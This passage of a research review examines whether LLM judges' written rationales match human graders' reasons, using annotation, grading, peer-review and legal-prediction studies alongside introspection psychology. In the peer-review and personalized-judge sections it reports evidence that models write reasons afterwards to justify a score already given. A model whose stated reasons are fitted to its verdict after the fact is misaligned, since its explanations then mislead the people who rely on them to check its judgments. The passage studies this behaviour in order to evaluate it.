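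| Labels given by the four people | VariErr: same category | VariErr: cosine | LiveNLI: same category | LiveNLI: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.76 | 52.9 | 0.62 | 58.1 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 52.8 | 0.56 | 54.5 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 49.2 | 0.60 | 55.3 |
| Two the same, two others | 0.50 | 48.2 | 0.54 | 53.6 |

In VariErr, the cosine similarity between explanations falls by less than five points from full agreement to the greatest disagreement, and it barely changes when one person out of four dissents. In LiveNLI, similarity doesn't consistently fall as disagreement grows, because explanations are more similar when people split two against two than when only one dissents.

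The cosine figures somewhat understate the effect of disagreement, because each one averages over all six pairs of people, and with only three labels, at least one pair always agrees. If the agreeing pair's reasons in VariErr's bottom row are as similar as those in the top row, where everyone agrees, then the other five pairs average about 47.3. That is still less than six points below the top row. The bottom row also covers only 4% of VariErr's items, and items that cause disagreement may differ from the rest in other ways.

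Category agreement falls further, from 0.76 to 0.50 in VariErr. Some of this fall is almost automatic, because the categories are related to the labels. For example, people who say that the text doesn't mention something usually choose "neutral".

But in the bottom row, the same kind of reason often accompanies different labels. Only one pair in six in that row has the same label, while half of the VariErr pairs have the same category. So at least a third of the VariErr pairs (0.50 − 0.17) must have the same category but different labels. For LiveNLI, the minimum is 37%.

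Hong and colleagues found that, across all items, two people who gave the same category of reason usually chose the same label, though people often chose the same label for different categories of reason. Similar reasons are therefore some evidence of similar verdicts, but they are weaker evidence on the contested items, where someone checking a judge most needs to know whether to trust it.

Two LiveNLI workers based their answers for the same item on what the text leaves out, but chose different labels. The item's first sentence says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The second says that the hunches weren't realistic. One worker wrote that there was no information about whether the hunches were plausible, and chose "neutral". The other wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic",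 and chose "contradiction". They seem to have had different rules about what to conclude from missing information.

The same item shows a weakness of sorting reasons into categories. One VariErr annotator chose "neutral" and wrote that it wasn't clear whether the hunches were realistic. Another chose "contradiction" and wrote that they *could* be realistic, since the author gives potential evidence for them. LiTEx puts these explanations in different categories, although both annotators claim nearly the same thing about the hunches.

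People also chose labels as if they used different cut-offs. In LiveNLI, one worker chose "neutral" 52% of the time and another 26%. Workers also explained their choices differently. The second worker relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, compared with 16% for a third worker. If a researcher compares a judge with only one of these people, the similarity score will partly depend on which one they picked.

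### How well do people know their own reasons?

Comparing a model judge's rationale with a human's is most useful if the human's rationale accurately explains why they gave their score. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can reliably give such explanations.

The best-known evidence that people's stated reasons can leave out what influenced their choice comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had any effect.

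In another of their examples, which is closer to grading, students watched an interview with a college teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent. These were essentially the same in both versions, but students who saw the cold version rated them much lower. They also said that disliking these traits had lowered their opinion of the teacher, when their opinion of the teacher had actually made them dislike the traits. A grader who dislikes an essay overall might similarly find fault with its style and then give the style as the reason for the low score.

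In a third study, Nisbett and Bellows had people read a job applicant's file and make four judgments about the applicant. The researchers varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during the interview. They could compare each factor's real effect with the effect that readers reported. They also asked people who hadn't seen the file to guess each factor's effect.

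| Judgment | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The numbers are correlations across just five factors, so the differences between the last three rows mean little. But the readers' reports were always close to the outsiders' guesses, whether or not the reports were accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by applying theories about what usually causes them, mostly shared with others in their culture, rather than by observing the actual causes. The reports are right when the theory happens to match the actual cause.

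If they are correct, a teacher and a model judge trained on human writing could both explain a score using these shared theories. Their reasons would then match even if something else had influenced both scores.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were often wrong about which factors would matter. Some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Their studies also don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stocking study, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be able to report.

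People can also give convincing reasons for a verdict that was never theirs. In experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the face they had rejected had. The experiments don't show that people's reasons are wrong when nobody has tricked them.

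People can misjudge how much weight they give each factor in a decision. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 42 faculty members set university salaries for a series of profiles, and 40 of them also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights estimated from their past decisions predicted their other decisions better than their stated weights did. Negotiators who re-enacted a bitter strike at Dow Chemical also misjudged their own weights, and they were confident but wrong about their opponents' weights.

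However, people may know more than they can easily put into words. Reilly and Doherty had 40 accounting students evaluate 160 hypothetical job offers, then estimated the weight each student gave to 19 attributes. Eleven students returned and tried to pick their own set of weights from all 40. Seven succeeded, though a guess would be right only about one time in 40. Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognizing your own face in a set of pictures when you couldn't describe it well, but writing a rationale is more like describing the face.

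*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that people know what drives their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44.

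About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues also tested the theory that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does. They showed other participants all of someone's choices and paid them to estimate that person's weights accurately. These observers did worse than the people who made the choices, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. The people who made the choices evidently knew something the observers didn't, though Morris and colleagues say this knowledge might have come from memories of earlier choices instead of direct introspection.

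So are a teacher's written reasons more like the stocking shoppers' or the home renters'? The renters saw every attribute in a table, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. A teacher who scores an essay on separate criteria is in a similar position. Morris and colleagues think that people may be less aware of attributes that are less explicit, which would include many qualities of an essay. They also measured ratings of general weights over 100 choices, whereas a rationale is a free-text explanation of one score. (Participants did describe their choices in their own words, but the published analysis doesn't cover these descriptions.)

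Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be fairly accurate about what influenced their judgments when their training specifies what should count, as it does for university admissions officers. A teacher using a rubric can probably say correctly that factual errors lowered an essay's score, but is less likely to mention having read the essay straight after a brilliant one, even if that also lowered it.

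Even an accurate report may show only that the teacher remembers the rubric. To check for this, Nisbett and Wilson suggested testing whether people's stated weights predict their judgments any better than the weights they learned in training or the ones they think a colleague uses. Researchers could similarly test whether a teacher's written comments predict that teacher's scores better than another teacher's comments on the same essays do. If they don't, a judge whose reasons match the teacher's has matched what teachers generally say about such essays, which gives little information about this teacher's own standards.

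## Studies of grading: do reasons match more closely when scores match?

Few studies have collected written reasons from both human graders and model judges for the same work. Hua and colleagues did, and they also sorted the results by how far apart the scores were, which makes their study the most direct test of whether reasons match more closely when scores match.

### Thirty emails and seven models

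The emails answered an exam question from Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese, a college-level course for American high-school students. In the question, a friend asks how the climate is changing where the student lives and how this affects people. Two certified AP raters scored every email, but only the first rater's reasons were available. The first rater also prepared the models with scored examples, some from the exam board and some that the rater had already marked.

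The models may therefore have picked up the first rater's habits. Their scores show little sign of this, since four of the seven models agreed more closely with the second rater. Checking the reasons in the same way would require the second rater's comments, which would also show how similar two humans' reasons are.

Hua and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between sentence embeddings. Before computing the embeddings, they deleted punctuation, Chinese characters and a standard list of common words. That list includes "no" and "not", so "coherent" and "not coherent" become the same text. This worsens an existing problem, because cosine similarity is often high even for statements with opposite meanings. Deleting Chinese characters also removes any Chinese phrases that a grader quoted as evidence.

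The table gives each model's quadratic weighted kappa with the two raters, and the average similarity of its reasons to the first rater's. The number of emails is in brackets. The bottom row, which isn't in the published study, pools the published averages, weighting each by its number of emails.

| Model | Kappa, rater 1 | Kappa, rater 2 | Similarity, same score | Similarity, one point apart | Similarity, two points apart |
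|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.452 (19) | 0.457 (11) | – |
| GPT-4.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.433 (16) | 0.479 (14) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.574 (18) | 0.622 (10) | 0.572 (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.451 (14) | 0.581 (1) | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.597 (15) | 0.610 (11) | 0.515 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.460 (14) | 0.544 (12) | 0.373 (4) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.446 (12) | 0.421 (12) | 0.392 (4) |
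| All seven | | | 0.490 (108) | 0.519 (71) | 0.448 (14) |

The two humans' scores agreed with a kappa of 0.87, and GPT-4o's scores agreed about as closely with each human's. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, gives 0.70 as the preferred level for automated scoring, and four of the seven models reached that level with the first rater.

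Hua and colleagues conclude that similarity was "consistently higher" when the scores matched, but their tables contradict this. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores were one point apart than when they were the same. The highest similarity in the study, 0.87, came from an email that o1 and the human scored differently. Across all 85 mismatches, average similarity was 0.507, slightly above the 0.490 for matches.

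Pooling the models can mislead if those with the most mismatched scores also write more like the rater, but comparing each model only with itself gives a similar result. Similarity is about 0.03 higher on emails where the model's and rater's scores differ by one point than on emails where they match, and about 0.06 lower where they differ by two.

The drop at two points is the study's best evidence for the original conclusion. All four models with any two-point differences show it, though for Claude the drop is only 0.002. Perhaps reasons diverge noticeably only when two graders see an email quite differently. But this evidence comes from 14 comparisons, and similarity typically varied by about 0.1 between emails within the same model and group. The models also graded the same 30 emails, so one odd email could affect several averages.

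The similarity tables also cover only 15 of Gemini 2.0's 30 emails. Its kappa and average score imply that at least eight of the missing emails had mismatched scores, compared with only one in the table. Including the missing emails might remove the slightly higher pooled similarity for mismatched scores. It still wouldn't support the claim that similarity is "consistently higher" when scores match, because five of the other six models also show higher similarity when scores don't match.

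Similarity would be hard to use for flagging doubtful scores. The similarity between GPT-4o's reasons and the human's ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 on emails where their scores matched, and from 0.35 to 0.60 where the scores were one point apart. A cut-off low enough to avoid flagging most of the matching scores would also miss most of the mismatched ones.

Including the mismatched emails doesn't change the earlier finding that models with higher kappas didn't write more human-like reasons. The rank correlation between kappa and similarity only moves from −0.11 to −0.07. Jiao warns against using the results of *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, a related study of ten models, to rank models because the sample was small. The sample here is also small, so these 30 emails show no clear relationship but don't rule one out.

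### How similar are two humans' reasons?

A similarity of 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two human graders' reasons would be. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) compared two cybersecurity experts and two models that rated 71 short technical explanations using the same rubric. Cotoranu compared the meaning of their written justifications using cosine similarity, and their structure using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is.

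The models' justifications were more alike in meaning and more stable in structure than the experts', even when the experts gave the same rating. So if a model judge gives the same rating as an expert but a different reason, the difference may be no greater than is usual between two experts. The study is exploratory and has only one pair of humans, who may have differed more in writing style than in what they valued.

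Human graders disagree about reasons even when they choose from a fixed list. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, annotators scored models' answers and also picked one of 13 types of error or response. They agreed well on the scores but much less on the types, with a kappa of 0.41 at best. Agreement between model judges and the humans followed the same pattern, with kappas of about 0.8 on whether an answer was right and 0.38 to 0.52 on the types. *CulturalRiddles* attributes the disagreement over types mostly to vague guidelines. For example, annotators could reasonably differ over whether an answer was "hallucinated" or was the wrong item from the right category.

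Graders can also agree that an answer is right and still score it differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar exam agreed that a candidate had answered both parts of a question correctly, but gave scores of 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had discussed the relevant law without giving its section number. Three model judges all noted the missing number and deducted a little for it, so their scores were closer to the 7 and 8 than to the 1.

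In *CLARA*, Xie, Anderson and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful human baseline because they compared both scores and reasons. CLARA is a dashboard that analyses students' group discussions. GPT-4.1 scores each discussion from 0 to 100 on seven aspects of collaboration and writes an analysis to support each score. Two or three education researchers did the same for ten discussions without seeing the model's work.

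Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rated pairs of analyses from 1 to 5 on whether they identified the same behaviour and reached similar conclusions. Pairs written by two humans averaged 3.50, and pairs written by a human and the model judge averaged 3.43, so the model judge's reasons were about as similar to a human's as another human's were.

| Aspect | Score gap, two humans | Similarity of reasons, two humans | Score gap, model and human average | Similarity of reasons, model and human |
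|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.8 | 3.63 | 6.8 | 3.00 |
| Climate | 7.9 | 3.40 | 6.9 | 3.55 |
| Constructiveness | 6.4 | 3.67 | 7.3 | 3.03 |
| Compatibility | 12.6 | 3.23 | 8.5 | 3.40 |
| Contribution | 7.2 | 3.77 | 9.0 | 3.90 |
| Conflict | 10.9 | 4.17 | 9.5 | 4.37 |
| Context | 20.0 | 2.67 | 13.5 | 2.77 |

The model's scores came closest to the humans' on communication, but its reasons there were among the least similar to theirs, and significantly less similar than two humans' reasons were to each other. Its reasons were most similar to the humans' on conflict, where its scores were further from theirs than on five of the other aspects.

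Xie and colleagues don't test whether reasons are more similar where scores are closer, but their figures allow a rough check. Across the seven aspects, the rank correlation between closeness of scores and similarity of reasons is 0.54 for two humans and −0.14 for the model and humans. The human correlation could be partly circular, because the similarity rating takes account of whether the two analyses reach similar conclusions. But that should also have raised the model's correlation, which is slightly negative. With only seven aspects, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The correlations rise to 0.93 and 0.39 if score agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha for the humans and rank correlation for the model.

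### What the comments contain

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions at a Spanish university. An instructor and three models each gave every answer a grade from 0 to 10 and a comment. The models saw the question, the answer and an ideal answer, but not the instructor's grade.

The models' grades correlated with the instructor's at 0.79 to 0.82. On average, DeepSeek's grades were about half a point too low, Qwen's were 1.3 points too high, and Gemini's were almost exactly right. Zhao and colleagues compared the comments by searching for typical phrases, such as "missing" for omitted content and "incorrect" for a misconception.

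| Comments containing | Instructor | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception | 15% | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| A suggestion | 16% | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Praise | 64% | 78% | 87% | 84% |
| Missing content | 78% | 63% | 60% | 89% |

These are overall rates, and Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether a model and the instructor made the same point about the same answer. But the rates limit how often they could have. Qwen could have flagged misconceptions in at most about a third of the answers where the instructor flagged one, and DeepSeek in at most half. DeepSeek made suggestions in 92% of its comments and the instructor in 16%, so they must have differed on whether to make a suggestion in at least 76% of cases.

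The gap was wider for answers that the instructor graded 0 to 2. The instructor flagged misconceptions in 31.5% of these answers, and the models in 5% to 7%. The models also praised around half of them, compared with 23% for the instructor. Generous grading explains only some of this praise, because DeepSeek graded more harshly than the instructor overall but still praised at least 47% of these answers.

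A phrase search misses misconceptions that a comment describes in other words. The instructor's comments were also about twice as long as the models', which gave them more chances to contain a given phrase. But length can't explain why the models' shorter comments contained far more praise and suggestions. A model's grades can evidently track an instructor's fairly well while its comments cover much less of what students have misunderstood.

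The models also scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, but these scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. They may mostly repeat one overall impression rather than give three separate reasons for a grade.

Similar scores can hide different preferences, and the evidence for this isn't limited to comments. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* examined how 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students related to the scores from human raters and Qwen. The scores were highly consistent overall, but Qwen gave more weight to grammar, vocabulary and complex sentences, while the humans tolerated small errors and cared more about content and presentation.

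Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, studied 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Human experts and three models scored each review out of 10 on nine criteria and wrote comments. The humans nearly always agreed more with one another than with the models, and the models agreed more with one another than with the humans.

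Wang and colleagues used a language model to count the problems identified in each comment. They analysed three humans. One commented on 24% of the criteria and averaged 3.8 problems per comment. The other two commented on 90% or more and averaged 1.3. The models always commented and always found a problem. When they assessed one criterion at a time, they averaged 5.0 to 8.2 problems per comment.

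For both models and humans, comments that listed more problems came with lower scores. The rank correlations were −0.17 to −0.47 for the three humans and −0.23 to −0.56 for the models. The models' comments were therefore related to their scores in much the same way as the humans' were, but the models' scores still differed from the humans'. Wang and colleagues counted problems without checking whether a model and a human found the same ones, so these results measure how consistent each grader's comments were with its own scores, not how similar the models' reasons were to the humans'.

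One of their checks compares similarity with agreement, but only between runs of the same model. They changed GPT-4o's instructions or settings in several ways and compared the new scores and comments with the originals. Leaving out a review's list of references changed the scores most, lowering the kappa with the original scores to 0.69. Yet the comments were more similar to the originals after this change than after any other, with a similarity of 0.73 on BERTScore, which compares words using embeddings.

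### When a judge knows the human's score

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, came closer to an experiment. They used 98 health research papers that specialists had reviewed in writing and scored from 1 to 4. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reviewed each paper three times under different settings, then did so again after the researchers gave it the human score.

When the model knew the human score, it corrected fewer than half of its wrong scores (31 of 68 that were too low and 38 of 82 that were too high). Preiss and Yang then measured how many of the specialists' points the model's reviews covered, giving half credit for partial matches. If shared reasons lead to shared scores, coverage should be higher where the model corrected its score.

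| Specialists' points | Score corrected | Score still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths, where the model first scored too low | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Weaknesses, where the model first scored too high | 0.24 | 0.20 |

There was little difference. Even when the model's score stayed too low, its reviews covered most of the strengths that the specialists had used to justify a higher one. The exception was the specialists' praise for the scale of a paper's evidence. Reviews covered 70% of it when the score was corrected and 34% when the score stayed too low. Preiss and Yang examined several types of point, so this result could be due to chance.

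The tone of the reviews changed more than their coverage did. When the model raised a score to match the specialists', its review usually put more emphasis on strengths and less on weaknesses. A model may therefore change its reasons to fit a score, which would make reasons and scores match even if the reasons had no influence on the score. (Another model, Qwen3-32B, measured the coverage, and Preiss and Yang didn't check its work against expert coding.)

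### Reasons that come before the score

In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) found what looks like a much stronger relationship. They asked Mixtral, an open model, to write scoring rules for 12 middle-school science questions. They measured how well the rules matched human-written ones with an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's rules that matched with the share of the human rules that the model found. Mixtral then used its rules to mark 100 answers to each question.

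| Rules that Mixtral used | Match with human rules (F1) | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.8% |
| Its own, after seeing other questions' rules and some graded answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| Its own, after seeing one other question's rules | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Its own, after seeing 11 other questions' rules | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| Its own, after also seeing a general description of each grade | 0.75 | 54.6% |
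| The human-written rules | 1 | 50.4% |

Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between the last two columns, which is misleadingly high because ranks ignore the size of the differences. Having any rules raised accuracy by nearly 14 points, but accuracy rose by only one point as the match with the human rules almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.66. The human rules themselves ranked second in accuracy.

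Some of the least human-like rules only checked for keywords. One awarded credit if the answer "shows the water molecules before and after heating", whether or not the student explained what heating does to them. Wu and colleagues point out that students who mention the right words usually understand the science, so checking for keywords works on ordinary answers. It would fail if students learned to write the keywords without the explanation.

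The rules also differ from a rationale because Mixtral received them as instructions before it scored anything. The experiment shows that good instructions help a judge, but not whether the reasons a judge gives for its scores predict their accuracy.

### Do better reasons come with correct verdicts?

A model judge's reasons could also be thorough and well argued without resembling a human's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) studied the quality of reasons in legal verdicts. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the Court had found a violation and explain why.

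Three senior law students compared the model's explanations with the Court's and rated how comprehensively the model handled each of four steps: whether the state had interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The students rated 60 explanations of 22 cases, because the model answered each case under more than one set of instructions.

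The correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08 (p = 0.55). Explanations averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. Giving the model an expert's description of how to reason about such cases produced the most comprehensive explanations but did not make its predictions more accurate.

This is weak evidence that quality and correctness are unrelated. Even if all 60 explanations were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33. The students' ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, and their agreement was barely above chance (alpha 0.09). Both would hide much of any real relationship. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right as often as GPT-5.4 was under two of the three sets of instructions. Many of the model's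 correct predictions might therefore have needed no legal reasoning.

The ratings also don't measure rationale similarity, since an explanation can cover all four steps well and still weigh them differently from the Court. In one case about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that staff couldn't reasonably be expected to check large numbers of them for hidden messages. The model's explanations missed this practical point and scored 2 out of 5 on the final step.

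The study's closest measure of similarity compares the paragraphs of the facts that the model and the Court cited. The model found over 80% of the relevant paragraphs that the Court cited, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case to the Court's 13, which lowered its F1 score to between 0.51 and 0.53. That score barely changed with different instructions, and Raina and colleagues don't report whether it was higher when the prediction was correct.

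## Judges conditioned on one evaluator's past scores

Seeing a particular person's past scores might let a model judge infer how strictly that person applies a rubric, which the rubric itself doesn't specify. Hirota and colleagues tried this with business experts who disagreed substantially with one another.

### Three judges for 307 business ideas

The experts gave 3,109 scores to 307 product ideas based on 116 patents. Twelve experts covered language processing, 11 covered computer science and four covered materials chemistry. Every expert scored an idea's specificity first. Technical experts then scored the idea's technical validity, innovativeness and competitive advantage, while business experts scored the need for it and the size of its market.

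The table shows how well the experts agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Dimension (scale) | Language processing | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (1–4) | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity (1–4) | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness (1–5) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage (1–4) | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Need validity (0–3) | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
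| Market size (0–3) | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

Only innovativeness shows moderate agreement in all three fields. Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts still had something in common, because they agreed better about which ideas were above average. They divided the number of ideas that both experts placed above their own median by the number that at least one of them did. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, ranged from 0.33 to 0.89.

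These figures are much higher than the alphas, partly because chance agreement gives a Jaccard similarity above zero but an alpha of zero. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33, which is what the computer science experts scored on technical validity and competitive advantage. Most of the other figures were between 0.42 and 0.57, so the experts agreed only somewhat on which ideas were stronger.

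All three judges received the patent, the idea and the rubric, and the rubric-only judge received nothing else. The personalized judge also received up to nine ideas with scores from the expert whose score it had to predict, while the aggregate judge received up to nine with scores from other experts. These examples included no reasons and always came from other patents.

The personalized judge usually predicted its expert's scores better than the aggregate judge did. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.40 for need validity and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size. It stayed at 0.23 for innovativeness, the dimension on which the experts agreed most, which makes sense because other experts' scores are a better guide when everyone has similar standards. But even the personalized judge often matched its expert poorly, with alphas near or below zero for three of the six dimensions.

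### What a correlation of 0.31 means

The study's correlation of 0.31 is calculated across pairs of experts. It compares the alpha between two experts' actual scores with the average cosine similarity between the reasons the judge wrote when predicting each expert's scores. *PBIG-DATA* (広田, 谷口 and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper in Japanese by the same team, reports this correlation as 0.311 for the personalized judge, 0.036 for the aggregate judge and −0.003 for the rubric-only judge.

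The two near-zero results are less informative than they seem, because neither judge had any real way to reflect what a pair of experts had in common. The judge without an expert's history gets the same prompt whichever expert it stands in for, so the reasons it writes for two experts about the same idea differ only through randomness in text generation. The aggregate judge's examples come from everyone except the target expert, so the pool of examples is nearly the same for any two experts.

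Those two results help rule out another explanation, which is that some pairs of experts might happen to share ideas that are easy to score and easy to describe in a standard way. Their scores would agree and the reasons would be similar, but this would produce a correlation for all three judges. Only the personalized judge shows one, so it probably comes from the experts' scoring histories.

The correlation is weak, however. Suppose we pick two pairs of experts at random and guess that the pair with more similar reasons also agrees more about scores. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, we would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

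It is also uncertain, because Hirota and colleagues don't report how many pairs they had. Twelve experts make 66 pairs, 11 make 55 and four make 6, so there were at most 127 in total. The real number is probably lower, because some experts will have had no ideas in common. Technical and business experts could overlap only on specificity.

A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs. With 127 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.14 to 0.46. With 30 pairs, it is −0.06 to 0.60, which includes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent, but one unusual expert could affect as many as 11 pairs.

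Some pairs may have had few ideas in common, which would make their alphas noisy. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than 0.31.

### Reasons written after the score

Hirota and colleagues conclude that personalized judges "do not merely replicate score distributions" but also capture how each expert evaluates ideas. The Japanese paper more cautiously describes the result as indirect evidence that experts have a consistent logic. That caution seems right, since the judge wrote all of the reasons.

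The prompt also asks for the score before the reason, and the reasons came from Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the judge writes each reason to justify a score it has already given. If two experts are both strict, their scores will often agree, and the judge will learn from either history to give low scores. It will then write similar criticisms to justify those scores, even if the experts had completely different objections to the ideas.

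One of the study's examples fits this explanation well. The idea was to use a patented technology for customizing interfaces in electronic medical records, giving staff in different roles different permissions. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalized judge also gave it a 2, calling it "a known use case in healthcare IT" but adding that this specific implementation was "not yet widely explored". The aggregate judge gave it a 4 and called it "a plausible but not obvious extension of the patent".

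Hirota and colleagues say that the judges agree in how they describe the idea but use different cut-offs for innovation, which is the same problem as before.

The personalized judge's reason also closely follows the rubric, which defines a 2 as "Known use case of similar technology, but not yet fully explored". The judge had already given a 2 and then more or less repeated the definition of a 2. If it often does this, two experts with similar scores will get similar reasons automatically. (The aggregate judge didn't do the same. The rubric describes a 4 as surprising and novel, and "plausible but not obvious" would fit a 3 at least as well.)

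A partial correlation would show how much of the 0.31 comes from the judge's scores. Let A be the agreement between two experts, R the similarity of the judge's reasons for them, and S the agreement between the judge's two sets of scores. The correlation between A and R with S held constant is:

r(A,R | S) = (r(A,R) − r(A,S)·r(R,S)) / √((1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(R,S)²))

If r(A,S) were 0.50 and r(R,S) were 0.62, their product would be 0.31 and the partial correlation would be zero. Both correlations are plausible, but Hirota and colleagues don't report the actual values.

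A more direct control is to compare reasons only for ideas that the judge scored the same in both roles. This needs no new data, because the judge's output already includes its scores. If the judge still gives more similar reasons for pairs of experts who agree more, the histories must have influenced the reasons in some way that the scores don't capture.

Researchers could also give the personalized judge's scores to the rubric-only judge and ask it to justify them without seeing any expert's history. If the similarity of these new reasons also correlates at about 0.31 with the experts' agreement, the scores alone are enough to explain the original result.

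Other systems for imitating individuals also predict the judgment before writing the reason. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), a classifier first estimates how likely an annotator is to choose each label. One of the two explanation methods then puts these probabilities into the prompt of a second model, which writes the annotator's supposed reason. The reason can fit the predicted label perfectly without having influenced it.

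### Do a person's own reasons help to predict their verdicts?

If people's reasons reveal their standards, a model judge should predict someone's verdicts better after reading that person's reasons. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing one response or "neutral" each time. They later watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud.

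Four models then predicted each annotator's other choices after seeing between one and eight examples. The table shows average accuracy.

| What the judge saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices with the annotator's reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Including reasons added 1.6 and 3.6 percentage points over past choices alone. The best results showed larger gains, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 58.1% on harmlessness when given eight examples and reasons, compared with 48.2% without any information about the annotator.

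Some of the benefit came from using the annotator's own examples, since replacing them with someone else's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But these figures average over several kinds of example, including some without reasons, so they don't show whether another person's reasons would have helped just as much.

The judges also learned little about what made each person different. When annotators disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted their choice correctly about 36% of the time. He and colleagues note that a method based on the majority view would always be wrong in these cases, but guessing at random among the three options would be right 33% of the time. Overall, the judges didn't reliably beat always predicting each annotator's most common choice.

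### Learning to explain like a particular person

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the comparison that the business study lacks, because they trained models on explanations that people wrote. They used VariErr, the labelled sentence pairs that Hong and colleagues also studied, and a second dataset in which four people scored how close two questions were in meaning, from −5 to 5.

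They first checked whether people have recognizable ways of explaining their verdicts. A classifier had to work out which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation, using an embedding of the sentence pair, the label and the explanation. It was right 41.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The main obstacle was that explanations of the same item resemble each other whoever writes them. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues embedded the sentence pair (a) separately from the label and explanation (b), scaled both vectors to length 1, and calculated:

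b − (a·b)a

Removing the part of b that points in the same direction as a raised accuracy to 56.5%. Averaging several explanations by the same person helped much more, because the remaining traces of individual items tend to cancel out. Accuracy was 79% with groups of five and 96% with groups of 50. A comparison between one judge's rationale and one human's may therefore depend more on the item than on either evaluator's habits.

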